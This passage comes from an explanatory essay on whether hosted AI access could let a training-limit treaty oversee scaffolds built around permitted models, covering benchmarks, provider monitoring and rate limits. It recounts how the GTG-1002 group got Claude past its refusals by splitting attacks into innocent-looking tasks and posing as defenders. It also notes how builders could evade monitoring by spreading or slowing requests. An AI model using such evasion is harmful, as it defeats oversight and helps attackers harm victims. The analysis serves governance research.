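# Hosted access versus released weights as a way to oversee what is built around permitted AI models

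## Hosted models, released weights and the software built around them

The developer of an AI model can keep it on its own servers and let customers send requests over the internet, which is called hosted access, or it can publish the model's files so that anyone can download and run the model. The choice matters for business and research, and also for proposals to limit AI by international agreement. Such an agreement could cap the training of new models and still allow capability to grow through software built around permitted models. Hosted access might give the agreement's monitors a view of that software and a way to stop some of it, because everything the software gets from the model passes through the company that runs the model.

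### Weights, requests and servers

A language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and its rivals, consists mostly of its weights, the billions of numbers that determine what text it produces for a given input. Training sets these numbers by repeatedly adjusting them against huge amounts of data, and they stay fixed afterward. A computer runs the model by using the weights to calculate a continuation of some input text. The weights are stored as files, so anyone with a copy and powerful enough hardware can run the model, and it will work the same as it does on the developer's machines.

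A provider is a company that runs a model on servers it controls and sells access to it. Most people reach a hosted model through a chat window. People who want their own software to use the model go through an API, an interface that lets a program send a request to the model and receive the answer. In September 2026, for instance, OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that customers could reach its new flagship model through OpenAI's API, Microsoft Azure and Amazon's Bedrock service, none of which gives customers the weights.

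The provider of a hosted model can store the account, time and length of each request, sometimes with the full text of the exchange. This store is called the usage record. The provider can also set a rate limit, which caps how much one account may use the model in a given time, and it can vet customers by checking who they are and perhaps what they want the model for. Some customers negotiate zero data retention, under which the provider does not store requests and answers after processing them. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Requests to it never leave the user's own computers, so the developer has no record to keep and no account to close.

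### What a scaffold does

A scaffold, or harness, is software around a model that gives it tools, memory, repeated attempts or cooperating copies of itself, without changing its weights. It is an ordinary program, often fairly short, and can run on the builder's own computer while the model runs in a data centre on another continent.

Suppose a builder wants a hosted model to fix a software bug. A simple scaffold could work as follows.

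1. It sends a first request with a description of the fault, a list of the tools on offer and an instruction to write a plan. The model returns a plan as text, and the scaffold saves it.
2. It sends the plan back with an instruction to choose the next action. The model returns a line in an agreed format, say a command to open a certain file. The model cannot open anything itself. The scaffold reads the line, opens the file on the builder's machine and puts the contents into the next request. This loop may go round many times, with web searches or trial runs of code in place of the file.
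3. When the model returns a proposed repair, the scaffold runs the software's tests. Where no tests exist, it can send the repair to a second copy of the model with an instruction to look for mistakes.
4. If the check fails, the scaffold sends the error message back and requests another attempt, or throws the attempt away and starts afresh. After several attempts it keeps the best one.

A question typed into a chat window may produce a single call to the model. The scaffold above could make dozens of calls for one task, and some real scaffolds make hundreds, all without changing the model's weights.

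A well-documented example is the puzzle solver that Johan Land, an independent researcher, built in late 2025 for ARC-AGI-2, a test from the ARC Prize foundation. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to infer the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other and apply it to a new grid, with two guesses allowed. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes how the program collects up to 29 candidate answers for each puzzle. Eight come from a text version of the grids, ten from a picture of them, and eleven from requests for a program that performs the transformation. The picture is slightly distorted because exact renderings did worse. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 supplies 21 of the candidates, Google's Gemini 3 supplies seven, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 supplies one. If the early candidates agree, the program stops there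 to save money.

Otherwise it sends all the candidates, with the reasoning behind each, to three more copies of GPT-5.2 that act as judges. Each judge names a first choice, worth two points, and a second choice, worth one, and the two grids with the most points become the two guesses. Land had tried simpler methods, but a majority vote did badly on the hardest puzzles because the models tend to agree on the same wrong rule. Using judges solved seven more test grids than a vote would have and accounted for 13% of the total cost.

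### How much a scaffold adds

ARC Prize tested Land's solver on puzzles that it keeps private, and announced on 3 February 2026 that the solver had scored 72.9%, at about $39 a puzzle. The best single model on the leaderboard that day was GPT-5.2 Pro, with 54.2% at about $16. Land also lists Gemini 3 Pro, at 54.0%, as a standalone model, but his own table shows that this entry was a refinement system by the company Poetiq. The second-best scaffold therefore scored about the same as the best model without one. The fairest baseline may be the ordinary GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting, since Land's solver relied mostly on that model. On its own, that model scored 52.9% at $1.90 a puzzle, so the scaffold added twenty points at roughly twenty times the cost. The paper has not been peer reviewed, but ARC Prize measured the headline score itself.

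On ARC-AGI-3, the successor test, a much thinner layer of software has a larger effect. The test consists of small turn-based games without instructions, and the score depends on how many moves the model needs compared with human players. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on it through two harnesses and published both sets of scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model writes for itself. The Provider Adapter harness uses two features of OpenAI's service. One preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests, and the other, compaction, condenses a long history when it nears the length limit. The reasoning effort in the table is a setting for how much the model works through a problem before it answers.

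| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

ARC Prize's summary compares the best score in each column, 62.7% and 99.9%. The bottom row is more informative because, as The Next Web pointed out in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra in the Provider Adapter with reasoning switched off still beat the same model at full effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. The higher-scoring run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

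One can object that the adapter only restored what the Standard harness had taken away. OpenAI had made that case about an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in July 2026, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI turned on the same two features and, by its own figures, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with about a sixth of the output. OpenAI argued that it trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning, and that a test without it measures the harness. ARC Prize replied, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, that official scores leave out provider-specific settings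 to keep comparisons fair.

Both sides have a point, but their disagreement hardly matters for oversight, because the same weights performed at very different levels depending on the software between them and the task, without any further training. A regulator who approved Astra after testing it only in the Standard harness would have badly misjudged what its users could get out of it.

*Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* makes a more extreme claim, that Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for building scaffolds, raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from an official 30.16% to 99.95%. The figure deserves little weight because it comes from the toolkit's own makers and may rest on a different set of games from the official score.

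All these numbers come from puzzles, which suit scaffolds unusually well because a scaffold can easily produce a candidate answer and often check it against the examples. The British government's AI Security Institute has tested frontier models since November 2023 in fields that include chemistry, biology and cyber attack, and published its findings in December 2025 as the *Frontier AI Trends Report*. According to the trade association techUK, in *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute found that scaffolding remained a key factor in advancing the frontier in these fields too.

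Land's lead did not last long. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists Claude Fable 5, dated 9 June 2026, at 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2, some sixteen points above Land's solver four months after its record. By September DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a model from a Chinese developer that releases its weights, had matched the solver's 72.9%. Land had written that newer models were already closing the gap at a fraction of the cost, and that his design would score higher on a stronger model but by a smaller margin over that model alone. It is now hard to tell on ARC-AGI-2 whether he was right about the margin, since the best models score around 95% and leave a scaffold almost nothing to add.

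Each scaffold becomes obsolete when somebody trains a better model, so in the current market it is reasonable to see scaffolds as a temporary problem. That would stop being reasonable under an agreement that froze training, because no better models would replace them and their builders would go on improving them on top of a fixed set of models. Land built most of his design against earlier models and moved it to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 in December 2025, so good designs do seem to carry over. How far scaffolds could advance on a fixed model is unknown.

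### A common currency for training and scaffolds

Researchers had already observed that people can make a finished model much better. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) surveyed such improvements, which they called post-training enhancements, and sorted them into five types: tool use, prompting methods, scaffolding, ways of choosing among several solutions, and better data for fine-tuning (a short extra round of training). Gains on a mathematics test and a coding test are hard to compare, so the researchers converted each gain into training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. For a model trained with compute *C*, they estimated the compute *C′* that a model without the enhancement would need to perform as well as the enhanced one. The ratio *C′/C* is the compute-equivalent gain.

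Most of the enhancements Davidson and colleagues looked at had a ratio above 5, and some were above 20. LATS, an agent scaffold in which a model plans, remembers and learns from failed attempts, had a ratio above 10 on a coding test, at about 80 times the running cost. Using a trained checker to pick the best of 100 candidate solutions had a ratio above 26 on a mathematics test. Davidson and colleagues worked from other people's published results, ran no experiments of their own, and said they had little confidence in any single estimate. A ratio of 10 on one coding test also does not make a model as good overall as one with ten times the training, and the models are three generations old or more. Their remark about who can build enhancements still holds. They put the computing cost of training GPT-4 at around $50 million, which few organisations could pay, whereas a very wide range of people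 could build an enhancement. Land, working alone, spent less than $2,400 on a full run through the 120 public puzzles, going by his cost per puzzle.

### Why a limit on training misses this

The most detailed draft of an agreement to limit AI training comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation which holds that superhuman AI built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. A regime is such a coalition together with the bodies that monitor and enforce its rules, and a permitted model is one that those rules allow people to use.

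The draft measures training in floating-point operations, the elementary sums that AI chips perform. Its limits are these:

- Any training run above 10²² operations needs advance approval, and inspectors monitor it.
- Post-training above 10²³ operations is illegal. Post-training means further training of a finished model, and the draft counts under it any training of a model that existed before the agreement.
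- All training above 10²⁴ operations is illegal.
- Any cluster of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100-equivalents has to sit in a declared facility under monitoring. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100, a common AI chip.

MIRI's *Summary* of the draft puts the cost of sixteen such chips at roughly $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university laboratory might own about that many. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s running at a realistic speed would reach 10²² operations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. Together, the limits leave small users free while preventing anyone from training a large model on so few chips in any useful time.

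The draft does little to restrict scaffolds through its rules on training, research or chips. It defines a training run as a process that optimises a model's parameters, or weights. Calls to a finished model change no weights, so a scaffold that makes a million of them adds nothing to the total counted as training. Scher and colleagues' restrictions on research are meant to hold back the methods used to create frontier models, but their definition of those methods excludes any that do not change a trained model's parameters, "such as prompting". Under the chip rules, someone who runs a downloaded model with a scaffold on fewer than 16 H100-equivalents needs no permission. Someone who uses a hosted model is using chips in a monitored facility to run existing AI services, which the monitoring is meant to allow.

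The draft partly addresses this problem. Its first article forbids any activity that materially advances toward superintelligence, and its definition of AI covers any computational system that performs cognitive tasks, which would include a model together with its scaffold. According to the notes on restricted research, a ban would have to cover algorithms for running models as well as for training them. But the restricted research article lists only training methods and chip technology. The draft therefore has a general prohibition that covers scaffolds, but no numerical limit that an inspector could check. Scher and colleagues concede that controls on running models would be more invasive than what they propose.

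Davidson's ratio gives a rough idea of the size of the gap. If a model trained at the draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ operations were given a scaffold worth a factor of 10 on some task, it would perform that task like a model trained with 10²⁵. Only about thirty models had passed that level by 2025, according to MIRI's summary. Fine-tuning could also go unmonitored. Davidson and colleagues found that it typically takes under 1% of the original training compute, which for this model would be under 10²², the point at which the draft's monitoring begins.

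### Structured access

Scaffolds built on hosted models still need to make many calls, which the host receives. The idea of governing AI at the point of access goes back to Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022). Shevlane thought the debate over whether AI researchers should publish their models had the wrong focus. A model is both information, in the form of a file that people can copy and inspect, and a tool that does work. Publishing it gives people both, whereas a developer who keeps the file and answers requests gives them only the use of the tool.

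Shevlane used the chatbot DialoGPT to show the problems with releasing a model. Microsoft researchers worried that it would produce offensive text, so they published it without the code that turns its calculations into sentences. Users either could not generate any text or found substitute code online and had full use of the model. Shevlane argued that no amount of information about how to do something is enough for the good uses but too little for the bad ones. A developer also cannot take information back or stop its recipients from passing it on. A hosted model avoids these problems because the developer can monitor its use, shut out people who break the rules and withdraw a capability that turns out to be harmful.

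Shevlane distinguishes controls on use from controls that stop people from modifying or reproducing the model. A scaffold neither modifies nor reproduces the model, so only controls on use can restrict it. The misuse he had in mind, such as mass-produced disinformation, tends to be visible in the model's answers. With a scaffold, each request may be harmless, such as a question about a grid puzzle or a fault in some code, even when a regime would want to stop what the requests accomplish together. Extending structured access from harmful requests to ambitious software therefore needs its own argument.

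### The argument in six steps

The argument runs as follows.

1. The gains from scaffolds come from calls to the model.
2. If the provider keeps the weights, every call passes through the provider.
3. The usage record shows who is building something that the regime should stop.
4. The provider can limit or cut off that builder in time.
5. The builder cannot get the same service under other names, or from a comparable model elsewhere.
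6. Providers answer to the regime.

Each of these has to hold, at least roughly, for the same builder at the same time, and some are more likely to hold than others.

The gains do come mostly from calls to the models. Without the three companies' models, Land's solver is just some prompts, some code for reading grids and a rule for adding up points, none of which can solve a puzzle. But a model can also write software that keeps working without further calls to it. When ARC Prize put Astra into a third harness, which let it run its own code, the model wrote a small library of programs for a single game: a maze solver, then a combat solver, then one for moving patrols, and a script that checked their predictions against what happened. A builder could use a hosted model to produce such tools, save them and give them to a weaker model run locally.

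The claim about keeping the weights is close to true by definition, though "the provider" may be several companies. Because OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon all sell access to Astra, a regime that checked only OpenAI's records might miss part of the traffic. The claim also applies only to hosted models. In mid-2026 the first milestone prize in ARC Prize's ARC-AGI-3 competition went to "The Duck", by Tufa Labs. ARC Prize (2026) describes it as a small open-source model that plays the games by writing and running Python code. This is also a scaffold, but its user can run the underlying model without a provider.

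Usage records show how many requests a program sends to a model. On the 120 public puzzles, Land's program sent 14,106 requests to GPT-5.2 alone, about 118 per puzzle. But plenty of ordinary commercial software must produce as much traffic, and it is much less clear whether usage records could be used to distinguish Land's program from that software.

Acting in time is hard. Land worked on his solver for several months, which would have given an attentive provider time to intervene. Once he published the full source code, closing his accounts would have removed one user of the design but left it available to everyone else. OpenAI's improvement to GPT-5.6 Sol consisted of two settings, so a provider would have had no time to intervene.

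Land's experience also gives some idea of what partial limits achieve. Only 2,216 of those 14,106 requests succeeded. The rest hit rate limits, timeouts or server errors, but the run still finished. For the official test on the withheld puzzles, ARC Prize used OpenAI's zero data retention mode, which at that time disabled the model's use of tools, so the solver could not test and correct its code as it went. It scored about three points lower than on the public set, and Land thinks the missing tools were one of three likely causes. OpenAI had unintentionally switched off part of the scaffold, which still beat every individual model on the leaderboard.

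If one provider cut off a builder, the builder could shift the work to others. Land's solver already used three. OpenAI's records would have shown most of the work, Google's a quarter of the candidates, and Anthropic's only one candidate per puzzle, too little to stand out. The three providers' models are also close substitutes. In ARC Prize's November 2026 results, the newest flagships from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic scored 95.8%, 94.2% and 93.8% on ARC-AGI-2. Cutting off a builder therefore has little effect unless the providers act together and open-weight models, some of which already match Land's 2026 record, fall far enough behind to be a poor alternative.

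Shevlane anticipated the objection that structured access concentrates power in the companies that own the models, and answered that governments or other outside bodies could make the decisions about access instead. Without something like that, providers have poor incentives to oversee their customers. They earn money on calls, so they benefit when a customer's software makes a hundred of them per task. OpenAI ended its July post by recommending that developers use the settings that had tripled its score, and it uses the same settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product. Providers also build scaffolds themselves, probably some of the best, and a regime that relies on them to monitor their customers does not by itself enable anyone to monitor the providers.

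## What a provider can see of the software built on its model

The third step in the argument for hosted access is that providers can tell from usage records who is building something the regime should stop. Providers receive a great deal of text, but it is less clear that they can work out from it what a customer's software does, and Anthropic has been fairly open about where it has failed to do so.

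### What one request carries

According to Anthropic's documentation, a request to one of its Claude models includes a key that identifies the customer's account and a workspace within it. The request can also carry:

- a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions such as "review this code for errors"
- a name and description for every tool on offer
- the conversation so far, with the results of any tools that the scaffold has already run

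The provider can also record when each request arrives and how much text each request and response contains. A customer acting for someone else can attach an ID for them, but Anthropic doesn't require it.

The API keeps nothing between requests, so the sender has to include the full history every time, as Anthropic explains in *Messages examples*. A late request from the bug-fixing scaffold described earlier would typically contain the plan, the files the scaffold had opened and the error messages from failed repairs. Anyone who read that one request would learn most of what the software had done. The history is not fully reliable, though, because the customer's program writes it and can shorten it or present another model's answer as Claude's.

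The customer runs the program that decides what to send next, when to stop and which answer to use. The provider cannot see the customer's calls to other companies' models or what the customer does with the results. It knows the software's purpose only if the customer states it or the text reveals it.

Land's puzzle solver shows how much a provider can see even when parts of the software run elsewhere. Land's own code added up the judges' points, and OpenAI received none of his calls to Google and Anthropic. But the solver sent every candidate answer, with the reasoning behind it, to the GPT-5.2 judges, so OpenAI still received what Google's and Anthropic's models had written. An engineer who read a single judging request would have understood much of the design.

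The hard part is finding that request among thousands of others and working out which of them belong with it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API, where a tool call is a request by the model to use a tool. The researchers had "no reliable way" to group requests that belonged to the same task, so they rated each call separately, using the instructions and history that came with it. A provider would face the same problem with Land's solver. Each candidate answer starts a new conversation, so the requests share no history, and the provider would have to guess from timing and wording that they were related.

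Anthropic's researchers could not tell whether the financial trades that Claude ordered for some customers ever went through. They also suspected that many apparent data thefts were security tests. These limits are partly a choice, because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the underlying data themselves. An investigator allowed to read everything in one account would learn much more, but would first need a reason to open it.

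The same researchers saw far more of Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, because the company can link its requests from start to finish. They found that the typical stretch of work lasted about 45 seconds, and that the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in about three months. They could not have calculated either figure for a customer's own scaffold.

### Three ways to reach the same model

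With a plain API call, the customer's program runs the loop and the provider receives one request at a time. Anthropic also offers a ready-made harness that runs the loop on its own servers, according to its *Claude Managed Agents overview*. The customer defines the task and the tools, and Anthropic's software calls the model and handles failures. Each run leaves a log of every model call, tool call and result, and Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* explains that the whole run can be reconstructed from this log. Customers may run the tools on their own machines, but the transcript still persists until they delete it, and Anthropic does not offer zero data retention for this service.

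Anthropic can then see the whole scaffold, unless the customer has built another one around it. A customer could write an outer program that starts hundreds of sessions, compares their results and starts more. That program would stay on the customer's machine, so Anthropic would have to guess which sessions belonged together.

When a customer uses a model through another company's cloud, what can be seen of the customer's software is split between the two companies. Going by AWS's documentation, a Claude request sent through Amazon's Bedrock service carries the same system prompt, messages and tool descriptions as one sent directly to Anthropic, but the customer signs in with Amazon's credentials. For its most capable models, listed in *Covered Models*, Anthropic by default requires requests and answers to be stored for 30 days on every platform, because some misuse shows up only across many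 requests. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the stored data stays with Amazon for customers using Bedrock and with Google for customers using Google's cloud. A customer can also buy Anthropic's own platform through Amazon, in which case Anthropic handles the data.

| | Plain API call | Agent loop on the provider's servers | Another company's cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
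| Text of the requests | Provider | Provider | Cloud company, with automated checks by the model's developer |
| Which requests form one task | Customer knows, provider guesses | Provider, within each session | Customer knows, both companies guess |
| Controlling code | Customer | Provider, except for any outer program | Customer |
| Account details | Provider | Provider | Mainly the cloud company |

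An oversight regime could give providers the clearest view by requiring anyone doing sensitive work to run their agent loops on a provider's servers, but this would reduce flexibility. Anthropic recommends the plain API for "custom agent loops and fine-grained control", which anyone trying to design a better scaffold needs.

### Traffic that looks like a scaffold

A provider can see some signs of a scaffold in its traffic. A scaffold that gathers many candidate answers sends a burst of similar requests at once. One that works through a long task sends requests in close succession, each a little longer than the last, at any hour and faster than anyone could type. The same system prompt appears thousands of times. If there is a checking stage, text the model just produced appears in a new request, with an instruction to score it or choose among several versions. The provider can spot bursts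 from request counts and times alone. To spot repeated instructions or graded answers, it has to compare texts, which software can do.

But ordinary businesses do all of this too. Anthropic sells a batch service, documented in *Create a Message Batch*, for submitting many separate requests together. A shop translating its product descriptions sends the same instructions with each one, and a company with a customer-service bot may well use a second model call to check every reply.

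Three hypothetical customers each send 200,000 requests a day. All three use a system prompt about software work, tools for opening files and running code, and a round of calls that grades earlier answers. The first is a bank maintaining its payment software, the second is a small team trying to top the leaderboard of a coding benchmark, and the third is a group whose agents propose, run and analyse experiments on new ways to train AI models.

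The contents of the files would probably distinguish the three customers, though counts, times and tool descriptions would not. The bank's requests contain payment code and involve the same programs for months. The benchmark team repeatedly sends the same few hundred problems, with small changes to the instructions between rounds. The research group's requests are full of training scripts and experiment logs. With the full text, an automated reader could probably sort these customers correctly most of the time.

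The provider would have more trouble telling the research group apart from its other customers. Banks train models to detect fraud, and their staff would send similar requests. Anthropic's researchers found agents that entered machine-learning models in data science competitions, which is a mild and presumably harmless form of automated AI research. About half of the tool calls they sampled concerned software engineering, so a prohibited project would resemble the most common kind of traffic. A group that expected scrutiny could also use the hosted model only for routine coding and do the revealing work with an open-weight model on its own machines.

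The benchmark team may also deserve more attention than it would get. Regulators concerned about scaffolds would want to know about people who spend months improving one against a test, as Land did, but the text those people send to the model contains nothing alarming. A provider can't look for prohibited work until somebody defines it, and Scher and colleagues' draft agreement has only a general prohibition that applies here.

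### An espionage campaign built around Claude

Providers have caught prohibited scaffolds. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group it calls GTG-1002, which the company believes with high confidence is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group built an automated system around Claude Code and used it against roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work and that people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

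The attackers' software kept track of the whole operation and gave Claude small tasks, each of which looked legitimate on its own. The attackers also claimed to be doing defensive security work. Claude is trained to refuse harmful requests, but these tactics got past that training for a while.

Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September 2025 because it was sustained. At the peak, the group sent thousands of requests, often several per second. (Anthropic first reported "thousands of requests per second" and corrected this the next day.) Far more data went into the model than text came out, which the investigators took as further evidence that Claude was analysing stolen material rather than writing explanations for a human reader.

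The inquiry took ten days. Anthropic closed accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations where it thought this appropriate, and worked with the authorities. It later improved its classifiers for cyber attacks and started developing systems to detect them earlier.

Anthropic's account supports the idea that a provider can detect what a scaffold is doing from its pattern of requests over time, even when every single request looks innocent. But the circumstances made detection easier. The attackers used Claude Code, whose requests Anthropic can link into whole sessions, and they worked conspicuously fast. Break-ins also leave traces at the victims, which can confirm a suspicion. A group automating AI research has no victims and could slow its requests to the pace of an ordinary business. The account also comes from Anthropic alone, which does not say when the campaign began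 or how many innocent accounts set off the same alarms.

### Fifty builders among a million accounts

The number of innocent accounts matters because prohibited builders will be rare. In an invented example, a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, and 50 of them are used to build something the regime prohibits. The provider's detector catches 90% of the 50 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

- True flags: 0.90 × 50 = 45
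- False flags: 0.01 × 999,950 ≈ 10,000
- Share of flags that are correct: 45 ÷ 10,045 ≈ 0.45%

A provider that closed every flagged account would cut off about 220 innocent customers for each prohibited builder. If 50,000 accounts have scaffold-like traffic and the detector reacts to such traffic, nearly all the false flags will fall on those accounts, and a fifth of the 50,000 will be flagged. These accounts are also likely to belong to some of the provider's best customers.

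A catch rate of 90% may well be generous. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) compared the judgments of Anthropic's safety classifiers with separate ratings by a Claude model. The classifiers had flagged only 31% of one group of conversations, role-play without limits on sensitive themes, which the paper identified as a likely blind spot. The classifiers had also wrongly flagged people who wanted help with their résumés, programmers with security questions, and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing combat statistics. Each of these conversations can be judged on its own, so they are easier to classify than a scaffold spread over thousands of requests.

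A second stage of review could remove most of the false flags. Suppose that reviewers spend an hour on each flagged account, recognise 90% of the real builders and wrongly confirm 1% of the innocent customers. This would leave about 40 builders and 100 innocent customers, so roughly 29% of the remaining flags would be correct. Nine or ten builders would go undetected. The review would take some 10,000 hours, or about five people working for a year. If the detector produced as many new flags every month, the provider would need sixty people, which a large company could still afford. A list of 140 accounts is also short enough for the provider to ask each customer what it is doing.

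These numbers overstate how well the reviewers would do, because they are based on the assumption that the two stages make unrelated mistakes. The innocent accounts that the detector flags are the ones that look most like guilty ones, so they are harder to judge correctly. If the reviewers wrongly confirmed 10% of them, 1,000 innocent customers would remain alongside the 40 builders.

Reviewers also need access to customers' requests, and the largest customers are negotiating terms that would leave reviewers with little to read. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system the company designed with more than 100 customers and a group representing the security chiefs of the largest American banks. Customers can keep the stored requests in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic's software searches the requests for patterns of misuse and sends alerts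 to the customer, whose own staff investigate. This is sensible protection against a stolen password or a rogue employee, but if the customer itself is the prohibited builder, the alert still goes to its own staff.

OpenAI is developing a similar system, Private Safety Processing, that tells the provider slightly more. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), automated checks look for patterns across related requests, and OpenAI receives the category and severity of any alert. It can then act against the account, but its staff cannot read the content unless the customer chooses to share it, for example in an appeal. Outsiders could not yet verify the central claim when OpenAI previewed the system in August, as The Next Web pointed out in *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. A regime could treat a refusal to share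 as grounds for restricting the account. Otherwise, the second stage of review would depend on the suspect's cooperation.

### Summaries that hide individual conversations

Providers can also study usage in bulk without anyone reading the conversations. Anthropic's Clio, which Tamkin and colleagues introduced in 2024, does this in several stages:

1. A Claude model reads each conversation and notes its topic and other features, leaving out private details.
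2. Software groups conversations whose notes have similar meanings.
3. The system discards any group with too few accounts or conversations.
4. A model writes a title and short summary for each remaining group, based on a sample of it.
5. Another check by a model removes summaries that still contain private information.

An analyst using Clio sees groups of conversations and their sizes, but not the conversations themselves. Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial chats whose topics they knew, and it recovered the topics with 94% accuracy. A run over 100,000 real conversations cost about $49, so a provider could afford to summarise very large amounts of traffic.

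In this form, Clio would almost certainly miss the 50 builders, because it is designed to discard small groups. Tamkin and colleagues warn that it is not useful for finding rare behaviour and may miss misuse spread subtly over requests to different models. Land's solver spread its requests this way, across three providers.

For safety investigations, Anthropic runs Clio without the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and a few authorised employees can trace the results back to accounts. These investigations found abuse that nobody could have recognised from a single conversation, such as many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic, or using an identical, complicated prompt structure to get sexual role-play out of the model. Some of the abuse was in formats that a simple text search would have missed. Staff reviewed the suspicious groups by hand before removing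 accounts, and Anthropic took no automatic action on Clio's findings alone. The method is well suited to finding one operator with many accounts, but it has very little to group when a builder has a single account and does unusual work, and it excludes trusted organisations with zero data retention.

Clio is now called Anthropic Insights. Anthropic (2026) reported that in spring 2026 it let outside researchers use the tool to investigate their own questions. Teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each studied about 250,000 conversations without reading any of them. The summaries the tool produces can still leak private information. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (*CLIOPATRA*, 2026) recovered private medical details from up to 65% of the artificial chats they targeted in a local copy of the system.

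METR is using its data to estimate how much time coding agents save, and hopes to learn something about how much they speed up research. A regime could ask every provider similar questions to get some idea of whether automated AI research was growing on permitted models, even without knowing who was doing it. It would have to interpret the answers carefully, because Claude's sorting of conversations depends on how the researcher words the question, and mistakes are hard to catch when nobody can check the results against the text. The pilot also left out Team, Enterprise and API customers, according to Anthropic's appendix, and most people who build their own scaffolds on Claude would be API customers.

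## How a provider can limit or withdraw a hosted model

A provider that suspects a customer of building something prohibited can cap the customer's use, refuse certain kinds of request, end the customer's access or withdraw the model from everyone. The fourth step in the argument for hosted access is that at least one of these measures stops the builder in time. Providers used all four measures in 2026, though hardly ever because a scaffold had become too capable.

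| Means | What the builder loses | Who else bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | Speed | Other heavy users, if the cap is general |
| Blocking kinds of request | The steps that a filter recognises | Customers whose innocent requests look similar |
| Ending one customer's access | The model, until the builder finds another account or another model | The customer's own users |
| Withdrawing the model | The model, for as long as it stays off | Every customer |

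### Why a rate limit mostly delays

Many scaffolds succeed by having the model attempt a problem repeatedly. Suppose a model solves a hard programming problem in 10% of attempts, the attempts are independent, and the builder can recognise a correct program by running tests. All *n* attempts fail with probability 0.9ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9ⁿ.

- 10 attempts: 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%
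- 20 attempts: 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%
- 44 attempts: 1 − 0.9⁴⁴ ≈ 99%

If the provider allows ten attempts a day, the 44 attempts take five days instead of the hour an uncapped scaffold might need. The builder still gets the answer, and has a 65% chance of getting it on the first day.

The delay grows quickly with difficulty. If only 1% of attempts succeed, the builder needs 459 of them to be 99% sure of a correct answer, which takes 46 days. At 0.1%, the builder needs 4,603 attempts, which take about fifteen months. Real attempts are less independent than the formula assumes. Land found that models tend to agree on the same wrong rule, so a builder may need even more attempts, and no number of attempts will solve some problems. Extra attempts help much less when nobody can tell a right answer from a wrong one, so the cap also matters less in those cases.

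A cap on requests probably slows the design of a scaffold more than its use. At 1,000 requests a day, the 2,216 successful requests in Land's full run would take more than two days, and comparing fifty versions of the design, with one full run each, would take almost four months. In the current market a better model might overtake the design before then, but under a freeze on training the builder could wait.

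A low enough cap can still slow a suspect while the provider investigates. Anthropic took ten days to investigate the espionage group GTG-1002. Over ten days, a suspect limited to ten attempts a day could make 100 attempts. That would almost certainly solve a problem with a 10% success rate per attempt, and would have a 63% chance of solving one with a 1% success rate. To delay the suspect, the provider would have to set the cap much lower. This would come close to closing the account, and most of the accounts the provider flags will belong to innocent users.

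The caps on today's consumer plans serve a different purpose, which is to ration computing capacity. Claude subscriptions have a five-hour limit that restricts bursts and a weekly limit that restricts total use, according to AI Central's *When 20 is 10*, a post on a commentary blog. In June 2026 a subscriber to the $200-a-month plan sued Anthropic, claiming that he got six to eight times the basic allowance when the company had advertised twenty times. That summer Anthropic temporarily raised the weekly limit for Claude Code by half as a promotion. Companies can loosen such caps whenever they have spare capacity or want to please customers, so a regime that relied on caps would have to set them itself.

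### Limits on outside agent programs

In 2026 Anthropic used access rules and prices against a whole class of scaffolds. Claude subscribers pay a flat fee for a monthly usage allowance, and many used theirs to run agent programs that Anthropic had not written. The most popular was OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold that the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released in November 2025. It gives a model lasting memory and tools, and users can send it instructions through WhatsApp or Telegram.

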